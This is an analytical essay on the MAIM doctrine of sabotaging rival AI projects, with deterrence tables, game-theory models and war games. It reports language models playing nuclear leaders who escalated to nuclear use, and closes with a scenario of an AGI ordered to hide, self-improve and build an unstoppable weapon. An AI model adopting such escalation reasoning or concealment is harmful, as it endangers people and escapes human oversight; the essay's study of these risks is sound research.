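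Sabotage could also change which country leads in AI, because the leading countries may be only months apart. If the United States were six months ahead and an attack delayed it by a year, China would lead by six months, provided that its own data centres had not been destroyed. In the Iranian case, Israel already had nuclear weapons and Iran had none, and a two-year delay to Iran's programme did not change that.

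## Would the threat of sabotage deter a rival or provoke a war?

Sabotage would probably delay a rival's AI project rather than end it. The threat of a delay might still keep a government from trying to build superintelligence, if the government believed the threat and thought it would lose too much by trying. The threat might also lead to a war that neither side wanted.

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so nobody has to carry out a threat as long as nobody attacks. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack an AI project before the project has harmed anyone, so keeping the balance may require somebody to commit the first hostile act. Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, because MAD depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM makes a kind of first strike official policy.

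The timing also affects whether a rival would believe the threat. A country that has just lost its cities has little left to protect, so its enemies can believe it would fire back. A government considering an attack on an American data centre still has all its cities and could lose them if the attack led to nuclear war.

### How MAIM compares with MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD work and ask whether MAIM has them too.

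| What makes MAD work | Does MAIM have it? |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | No |
| Each side can see an attack coming | No |
| Each side knows who attacked it | No |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Unclear |
| States are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Unclear |
| Both sides understand how the threat works | Not yet |

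Some of the differences in the table matter less than they appear to. Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the comparison holds it to the wrong standards. They are right that a state doesn't need to identify an attacker or keep weapons that could survive a first strike, because it can sabotage a rival's project without having been attacked. The risk of losing control also plays a different part in the two cases. Under MAD, states deter each other with nuclear weapons, so those weapons have to be safe to keep. Under MAIM, states are trying to prevent a superintelligence that might escape control, and that danger gives them another reason to act.

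MIRI uses a fairer test. It sets out seven conditions for any successful deterrent threat, whether the threat is economic sanctions or nuclear retaliation.

| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot reach its goal without crossing the red line | Not met |
| Others can tell when it crosses the line | Not met |
| They can explain the line clearly | Not met |
| They are able to carry out the threat | Doubtful |
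| They are willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival hopes to gain | Doubtful |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain |

Better inspections and an earlier red line might fix the detection problems, but they would not make a government willing to attack a nuclear power, or make the rival fear an attack more than it wants superintelligence.

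### Why not race anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues, who argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. If the loss is the same, the state may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

The strength of this objection depends on how much worse failing is than stopping. Suppose a state values reaching superintelligence first at 100, stopping at 0, and failing because of sabotage at −F. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth (1 − s) × 100 − s × F. Racing is therefore better than stopping if s is less than 100 / (100 + F).

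| Cost of failure | Racing pays unless sabotage succeeds more often than |
|---|---|
| 0 | never deterred, short of certainty |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |

Rehman and colleagues suggest that a government that races and fails is no worse off than one that stops. If so, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Even if failing meant a loss of 10, a government would still race with a 90% chance of failing. Deterrence becomes much easier once the loss from failure is as large as the gain from success.

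The objection goes too far in treating giving up a bid for superintelligence and having it sabotaged as equal losses. MAIM would let a state keep its ordinary AI industry, so a government that gave up its bid would keep its data centres and the income from them, which it would lose if it raced and a rival bombed them. A physical attack would therefore leave a government much worse off than stopping would. Covert tampering with a single training run might leave it hardly worse off, so the kind of sabotage least likely to start a war is also the weakest deterrent.

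Governments may not decide by average payoff. At a failure cost of 10 and an 80% chance of successful sabotage, racing is worth 12 on average, but it fails four times in five. MIRI thinks a cautious government might refuse that gamble, which would help MAIM, but that fear, ambition or pressure at home could push leaders the other way. A government might also never clearly decide to race, and instead let private companies carry on because it feared that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

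The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe. If a state expects its rival to keep going, stopping could leave it dominated by that rival. Suppose stopping is worth −50 instead of 0, and failure is still worth −100. Racing is then the better choice until sabotage succeeds 75% of the time, up from 50%. A threat therefore works better if the state making it also promises to hold back. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI. He thinks the United States would be likely to escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own.

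### Making failure cost more

A state whose sabotage is unreliable can try to compensate by threatening more damage. If sabotage works half the time, the damage has to equal what the rival would gain by succeeding. If it works one time in five, the damage has to be four times that gain. When the rival stands to gain lasting dominance over every other country, losing some data centres is far too small a loss to deter it.

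MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, and so rely on punishment instead of denial. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* already ends with such wider hostilities. MIRI notes that strategists often regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. Sabotage that only disables a training run sets the victim back and gives it a grievance, but an attack on its ports or power grid harms people who have nothing to do with AI, which would put its government under great pressure to respond.

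Delaney lists what China might do to American AI if it were desperate enough, from cyberattacks to repeated assassinations of leading researchers to nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across much of the country. Delaney considers the extreme options much less likely than cyberattacks. A pulse might set American AI back by years, but it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and Washington would surely treat it as a nuclear attack.

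The most serious difficulty with MAIM between nuclear powers is making a threat that is both credible and large enough to deter. If a state threatens enough damage to outweigh what its rival hopes to gain, MAD already gives it strong reasons not to follow through. A smaller threat is easier to believe, but the rival may decide to accept the damage.

Better security for AI projects could make escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours mutual deterrence over a race, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone. A state might then fire at a data centre to uphold its threat, which would risk nuclear escalation. The victim would have little time to judge the attack, and it might not know whether a long-range missile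 carried a conventional or nuclear warhead until it landed.

### What would the victim do?

Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM's biggest weakness is that the victim can deter the sabotage. China, for example, might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that an American project will end with China under American control, and they count that as a loss of 100. An attack would halve the chance, which is worth 15 to them. They count a nuclear war as a loss of 200, so the attack makes sense only if they think it has less than a 7.5% chance of starting one. If stronger evidence raised their estimate from 30% to 80%, halving it would be worth 40, and they would accept a risk of war of up to 20%. On these figures, the threat is most believable when a government is nearly sure it is about to lose, and hard to believe while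 the rival's project is at an early stage, when everyone would lose least by stopping.

The United States could try to raise the expected risk of war by pledging massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe this, together with protecting the projects and hiding their progress, as an alternative to accepting MAIM. A defender of MAIM who commented on their essay called such a pledge "effective hardening" and conceded that it could work, but thought it would be destabilising. If China believed the pledge, it would lose the option of limited sabotage and have to choose between accepting American dominance and starting a much larger conflict.

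American policy already leaves some room for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney read the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review as warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear strike. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to a narrow range of severe non-nuclear attacks. Neither review named an attack on a data centre as a trigger or ruled it out as one.

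The current policy is less clear. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Joe Cirincione, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted as nuclear-news' *Pentagon’s secret plan* (2026), quoted Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the review, as saying it was "not designed to be a public-facing review". A rival may therefore never see the rules that would govern an American response.

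Officials have described the general direction of the new US nuclear guidance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) expects more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, and possibly less on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Colby wants options proportionate to American interests in regional crises, where the country's survival is not at stake. In testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), he said the added options were for deterring or responding to a "nuclear contingency", which suggests the planners do not have sabotage of AI in mind. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 24 November Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon to drop the plans, arguing that leaders may see smaller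 weapons as easier to use.

Both changes could affect MAIM. Nobody would readily believe that the United States would start an all-out nuclear war over a damaged data centre, but a threat of a single small strike would be a little more credible. Having more options for small strikes might discourage sabotage, but make it more dangerous if it happened anyway. If the United States also stopped planning to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces, those rivals would have somewhat less reason to fear American AI.

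The victim of sabotage would probably, in most cases, respond with something milder than a nuclear strike, such as sanctions or an attack on the saboteur's own AI projects. Delaney notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal. But AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack may look more threatening than the saboteur intended. American leaders might still compromise, because the public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. Delaney suggests that they could present a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns, to avoid appearing to give in. He also sees a risk that hawks would win the argument because giving in would look weak.

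### A hair-trigger balance

Under MAD, a government that is unsure what is happening can wait if its forces can survive an attack, because it can still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits could lose its last chance to act. Mazarr points out that if a state reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might be able to block the attack. A state close to superintelligence therefore has a reason to speed up and to hide how close it is, and its rivals have a reason to strike while they still can.

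Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". That description fits the last stage of a race better than the years before it. While both governments think superintelligence is a long way off, neither gains much by attacking this month instead of next. The pressure to attack grows as they come to believe that only months remain, and their evidence may be no better by then.

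MAIM has a safety margin that nuclear crises lack. Sabotage can begin with small, reversible attacks, and a false alarm that ends in a failed training run is far less serious than one that ends in a nuclear launch. This margin disappears if missile strikes are the only attacks that still work.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's defence

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangers critics attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence. They think rational states would escalate with or without the doctrine unless they found ways to cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt the leader's project nor steal its models. MAIM is meant to give governments a less drastic option.

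This argument works against anyone who assumes that data centres would be safe if nobody talked about attacking them. But Mazarr's evidence suggests that neither Washington nor Beijing expects defeat yet, and an official doctrine of sabotage could make them fear it. Even if the race is dangerous, it doesn't follow that threats are the best way to calm it. Mueller, who helped write the RAND critique, has since co-written an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

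Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that sabotage can deter without attribution, since the victim loses the project no matter who ruined it. But attribution matters a great deal once the victim wants to retaliate. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete by other means. If Russia did so secretly, the United States could blame China and end up in a conflict with the wrong country.

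Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the objection that a determined state would race anyway. They say MAIM could be useful even then, because escalating attacks would show the state what its rivals would not tolerate. The rivals might steer it towards safer methods by tying their most severe threats to the most dangerous ones, such as an intelligence recursion. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it ignored every warning and persisted, its rivals would have proof of its hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

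The argument about steering is good because a threat can change how a state pursues AI without making it stop. The argument about proof is much weaker. Any organisation that suffers a cyberattack is likely to improve its security, even if its project is harmless, so the attacker could end up treating a reaction to its own attack as evidence of hostility. Graded warnings also work only if the saboteur gives up its anonymity. In favour of warning by action, Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might take a small attack more seriously than another statement.

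### Is sabotage self-defence?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is acting coercively, while a rival that threatens to stop it is trying to preserve a balance. They remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect opinion to shift as governments come to understand the stakes.

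The reply is morally persuasive if the project really is a bid for dominance. But a government that believes its rival will otherwise reach superintelligence first can also sincerely describe its own race as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments now regard training AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

International law gives the reply less support. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that only an immediate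 and overwhelming need, with no time to deliberate, could justify such an act.

An attack to disable a rival's AI project would rarely qualify as lawful self-defence, because it would usually be preventive. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, although Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb. Covert tampering with a training run might not count as a use of force, though it could break other rules, such as the ban on interfering in another state's affairs.

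Some lawyers would call a threat imminent if the defender were about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack. That reading would make sabotage under MAIM much easier to justify. But a government relying on it would still need evidence that its rival intended to attack, and an unfinished AI project is unlikely to provide any.

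## What do game-theory models and war games show?

A government may consider a preventive attack even if it thinks its rival means no harm. The rival might sincerely promise restraint, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can explain a wide range of wars. Nobody has yet seen AI cause such a shift between nuclear powers, so researchers study the possibility with game theory and war games.

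### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year at 90% of this year, so the discount factor d is 0.9, and holding the whole prize for good is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. The winner of a war takes all of it permanently. The declining state's chance of winning is p before its rival's AI breakthrough and q afterwards, and war costs it c. Its choices are worth:

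- war now: p/(1 − d) − c;
- peace: at best 1 + d × max(0, q/(1 − d) − c).

The 1 in the second line is the whole prize, the most the rival can concede this year. From next year the rival will be stronger and will offer the declining state just enough to keep it from fighting. If the declining state would by then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, the rival can offer nothing.

| p | q | c | War now | Peace, at best |
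|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the breakthrough barely changes the balance, and a generous concession this year makes up for the loss. In the second row, no concession this year is large enough to do so. The rival would promise a bigger share in later years to avoid a war that would hurt both sides, but the declining state has no reason to believe the promise. With these figures, war becomes the better choice once q falls below about 0.42.

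The third row has the same large shift in power, but the cost of war is now half the value of permanent control, so the states do not fight. Any cost above 4 would prevent war, however far q fell. A secure second strike keeps the cost far higher than that, and Fearon expects it to stay high. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, though it could spread weapons of mass destruction and weaken social cohesion.

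In the third row, the declining state stays at peace because fighting would be worse, even though peace gives it 1 this year and nothing afterwards. The prize in the model is only what the two states dispute, so a nuclear power in this position could keep its own territory while losing influence everywhere else.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50% to 10% in yearly steps of five percentage points, with c still at 2, it would not do better by fighting in any year, because each year's concession would make up for the next small loss. The same fall in a single year would lead to war. The gradual progress Mazarr describes is therefore much safer than an intelligence recursion, even if the same state ends up ahead in both cases.

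Doubt about the size of the shift can also cause a war. Suppose the state in the first row is fairly sure that q will be 0.45 but thinks it might be 0.1. War becomes the better choice once the state puts the chance of the larger shift above about 11%. In another essay in the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that faster development could make the world more stable by ending that period sooner. But faster development would also compress the shift in power into fewer years, which starts the war in this model.

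Sabotage gives the declining state an alternative to war. If it reliably kept q at 0.5 in the second row, the state could count on at least 3 next year instead of 0, and that 3 is worth 2.7 today. Peace with sabotage would then be worth up to 3.7, minus the expected losses from retaliation and escalation. It would be better than war if those losses were below 0.7. The 3.7 figure is the best case because it assumes the rival still hands over the whole prize this year after being sabotaged.

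### RAND's model of the race

The commitment problem takes the rival's breakthrough as given. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked why two countries would rush to develop AGI when it might endanger them both. In their model, two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

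The winner gets A, and the other country gets B, the benefit of using AGI that somebody else developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the dangers of a riskier AGI, such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

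Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an average gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and a race are both stable.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one country's average payoff.

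| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | Only this country does | Only the rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the shared loss is 10, a country that expects its rival to be cautious still gains 6 by accelerating. When it is 30, accelerating alone leaves a country 14 worse off than staying cautious. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because that yields 30 rather than 14. Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival, much as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. It should stay cautious if it puts the chance that its rival is accelerating below about 47%. Raising the shared loss to 160 would raise that threshold to 90%.

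In the RAND model, restraint is stable only if both governments think the shared danger outweighs the advantage of going faster, and they can't use game theory to determine whether it does. This condition helps explain why other writers reach different conclusions about the same race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that works through many variations on the game, also rejects the usual framing.

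### What changes if the race has many rounds

Countries can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race that continues in rounds until someone develops AGI. In each round, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If they can observe each other, they can adopt a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

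This can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table's first row, assuming interim returns are the same at either pace, a country that cheats gains its extra 16 only if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 10%, cheating is worth 51.6, compared with 60 for staying cautious, but at 80% cheating is worth 62.8 and the agreement collapses.

A round here is the time a rival needs to notice the cheating and respond. Faster inspections would shorten the round, making an agreement easier to keep. An agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI approaches, because the race is more likely to end before the rival responds. An agreement that would have held in 2020 might therefore fail in 2027, even if neither government's preferences had changed. Abraham and colleagues' model treats the chance that AGI arrives as the same in every round, which is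 one of the assumptions they say future work should relax.

They acknowledge other assumptions that matter at least as much. In the model, the two countries are identical, they agree about every payoff and risk, and their governments control how fast companies move. Real governments may disagree sharply about whether AGI is dangerous. A country that comes second might also gain more than the model allows if it could copy the winner cheaply, and accidents caused by haste could provoke a public backlash that slowed the country that rushed.

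The shared cost is also the same whether one country races or both do, so a country in this model never has reason to stay cautious once its rival has started to race. If a second racer added more than 16 to the cost in the example, a country would do better to stay cautious even against a racing rival. With the smaller shared cost of 10, the game would then become chicken, in which each country wants to race while the other holds back.

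### When sabotage is one of the choices

Abraham and colleagues gave their countries no way to attack each other's projects. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds that option. The players are the United States and China, and the first version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The economy grows fastest if both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage.

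For that to happen, each country must be better off sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same. In an invented example, a country grows by 4% if only it sabotages, 3% if neither does, 1% if both do, and 0% if only the other does. Each country then sabotages the other, and both grow by 1% instead of 3%.

Root's result supports MAIM's prediction that rivals will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they adopt a doctrine. But it counts against MAIM as a form of deterrence, because a deterrent threat works only if a state can avoid the punishment by behaving well. In Root's first game, each country sabotages even a rival that cooperates, so neither gains anything by cooperating.

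Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the relationship less stable. The effect of the strike option fits the commitment problem, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon has a reason to attack first. Strictly, most such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive. The effect of repeated play is more surprising, since repetition can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. One possible explanation is that cooperation depends on being able to punish a cheat later, and a cheat with a wonder weapon may be too strong to punish.

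The prospects improve when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The shared danger plays the same role here as c in the model of the race.

The likelihood of mutual sabotage also depends on the payoffs. In the example with growth rates, a country gains one percentage point by sabotaging a cooperative rival. If it expected to lose more than that from retaliation, sabotage would no longer be the best reply to cooperation, and mutual cooperation would become stable. Between nuclear powers, even a small chance of escalation could far outweigh a point of growth.

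### Does MAIM have a stable equilibrium?

Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the critics' version of the game, each state can develop AI moderately, race for superintelligence or attack the other's project, and the prize for winning the race may be infinite. Racing is then always better than moderate development, and attacking also looks better.

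The conclusion is wrong as stated. If racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, both states racing is a Nash equilibrium. This outcome is dangerous, but neither state can do better by stopping alone. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices and finite payoffs has at least one equilibrium, although the players may have to choose at random. The more useful question is whether restraint can be an equilibrium.

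A model that assumes an infinite prize rules out deterrence from the start. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite prize has infinite expected value, so a state would race however small its chance of winning, and no finite punishment could deter it. The same reasoning would make nuclear deterrence useless against a state that saw the slightest chance of infinite gain. Governments might well value superintelligence very highly, but that is a reason to give the prize a large finite value and test whether deterrence still holds.

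Restraint can be stable when payoffs are finite. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, one state decides whether to bid for dominance, and its rival then decides whether to sabotage the bid. Suppose that if the bid succeeds, the bidder gains 100 and the rival loses 100, and that if it fails, the bidder loses 100. Suppose also that sabotage works 60% of the time and that a bid always succeeds without it.

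With these payoffs, a state does better not to make a bid if it expects sabotage that works more than half the time. The rival will carry out its threat of sabotage if it expects to lose less than 60 from retaliation, since sabotage spares it an average loss of 60. If both states are in this position, neither makes a bid and no sabotage takes place.

Modest changes can undo this. If the rival expects to lose 80 from retaliation, it will let the bid go ahead, and a bidder that knows this will bid. If the rival is willing to act but notices only 70% of bids, sabotage stops only 42% of them, and a bid is worth 16 to the bidder. The rival has to notice more than five in six bids before a bidder should expect to lose by bidding.

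MAIM can therefore produce stable restraint, contrary to what critics claim, but only if the rival is good at detecting bids for AI dominance and isn't too afraid of retaliation. Neither condition looks secure between the United States and China, so restraint based on sabotage alone would be fragile.

### People playing governments

Game theorists choose the moves and payoffs in advance, while players in war games can invent their own moves and misread one another, as officials do in real crises. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others.

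*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. In a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser, participants had to advise on an acute crisis for American national or economic security that was also a sign of how AI was developing. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage urged more aggressive responses.

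Abraham and colleagues' model would predict this, since a larger gap between A and B makes acceleration more attractive. The exercise can show that people reason this way when asked to advise a president, but not whether the advantage is real. The belief and the advice might also share a cause, since people who already distrust China may be more likely both to believe in a decisive lead and to recommend a tough response. The exercise is about American choices, so it reveals little about what Chinese leaders would do next.

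Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI in which four teams typically represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Its developers found that the companies usually ended up in a race, and that they stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said this was a growing concern.

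The organisers based their lessons on 43 games, which took almost 200 hours over four years. They found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between states less stable. This agrees with the estimates of how long physical attacks would delay a project, but it isn't independent confirmation. The organisers decide how much a lost chip factory slows a team, so the result partly reflects what they already believed.

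The games provide some evidence that players turn to force without a doctrine telling them to, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race itself creates the danger. But the organisers said only that this happens "sometimes", summarising their impressions of games with different players and events, so we can't infer how often it happens. Players also don't face the real consequences of starting a war, and may attack partly because the game is nearly over or because an attack makes a better story.

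The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a race between the United States and China. Exercises like these can expose gaps in a scenario, such as a government that has no reason to act as the scenario requires. They are much weaker as forecasts, because the organisers decide how quickly AI improves and what goals it has.

Two role-playing exercises about pausing AI had opposite results. In the first, an alarmed and competent American government led an international agreement to stop development for as long as possible. The pause held, and humanity kept control fairly easily. In the second, China's government was the alarmed and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

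A participant thought China had failed because it had less leverage. The United States had more computing power and international influence, and could expect to win the race if it refused a deal. This is a serious problem for any plan in which the weaker AI power has to restrain the stronger one, as China would under MAIM. But the evidence comes from one game of each kind, so different players or a few different decisions could have reversed either result.

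### Nuclear crises played by language models

Language models can play a long crisis many times at little cost and write down their reasoning at every turn. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

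One of the two fictional states had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a leader who took more risks. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words without numbering them, so the models had to work out which were more severe. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that player knew about the accident.

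At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The table shows how often each model went further, as a share of the games it played.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

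All-out nuclear war happened three times in the war games. Gemini chose it once. The other two were accidents. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the software turned each choice into an all-out attack.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats, displays or strikes, and only 18% of the time once a player had used tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

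King's College London's *Shall we play a game* found that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The paper quotes its reasoning before one escalation: "The risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes". Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 failed to predict the attack.

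Late in a race to superintelligence, a rival that has been patient for years might change just as suddenly. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also differed in what the players were fighting over. A cleaner test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

Payne also found support for the commitment problem. In every game about a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance moved against them or the opportunity passed. However, the scenario included a warning to at least one player that the opportunity might not come again. This weakens the evidence, because a model that gives this as a reason to attack may only be repeating the scenario's wording.

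Payne's claim that credible threats sped up escalation rests on very few games. Opponents usually treated Claude's threats as credible, and when Claude played itself, nuclear use began on turn four and the game ended on turn seven. But GPT-5.2's threats were about equally credible, and its game against itself lasted the full 40 turns.

The scoring may explain some of the violence. Two games ended at the deadline with nuclear strikes that counted as knockouts, so a player could win by doing something that would probably destroy both countries in reality. The game attached only a small penalty to war, and the theory of the commitment problem predicts that a declining state will fight under those conditions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how leaders would behave if they expected a rival to retaliate against their cities.

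Language models may also behave differently from people. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced the ones in Payne's games and might behave differently. The findings are most useful as a warning to governments that might ask a model for advice in a crisis, because a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests could recommend a nuclear strike when time is short.

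In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar game between two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate, and that researchers should find out. The cause could be the models' training, the wording of the scenario or the rules for winning. Researchers could start to separate these possible causes by replaying the same crisis with one change at a time, such as a rule that both sides lose if either launches an all-out nuclear attack.

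## Would deterrence hold among many states that control AGI?

Sabotage would probably only delay AI projects, and people can copy finished models, so several states might end up controlling AGI despite MAIM. They would then need a reason not to attack one another.

### The argument that somebody will strike first

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend), argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that this world would probably end in disaster even if every AGI obeyed its owner. The argument has four steps:

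1. The first AGIs will be instruction-following, meaning that they do what their controllers tell them, whoever those controllers are. People who run AI projects like power, and obedience is probably easier to build than concern for all of humanity.
2. The first group to control an AGI will find it hard to stop everyone else from building one. It would have to hack rival projects and then watch for new ones, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
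3. AGI therefore spreads, and more and more people control systems that can make themselves more intelligent.
4. Eventually somebody orders an AGI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself and invent a weapon that nobody else can stop.

Herd likens the result to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, since a successful attacker could prevent a second. Everyone knows the others could give the same order, so waiting looks riskier than acting. Herd also worries that the worst person will tend to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

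Schelling's model of surprise attack shows how extra rivals could make a first strike more likely. If peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.9, and being attacked 0, a state should wait as long as it puts the chance of being attacked below 10%. Suppose it thinks each rival has a 2% chance of attacking, independently of the others. It should wait if it has one rival, but if it has six, the chance that at least one attacks is about 11%, so it should strike, even though its estimate for each rival is still 2%.

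But the attacker would also have to defeat all six. If it had a 95% chance of defeating each one, it would have only a 74% chance of defeating them all, which makes striking first less attractive. It would lose this reason for caution if it found one method that worked against all of them.

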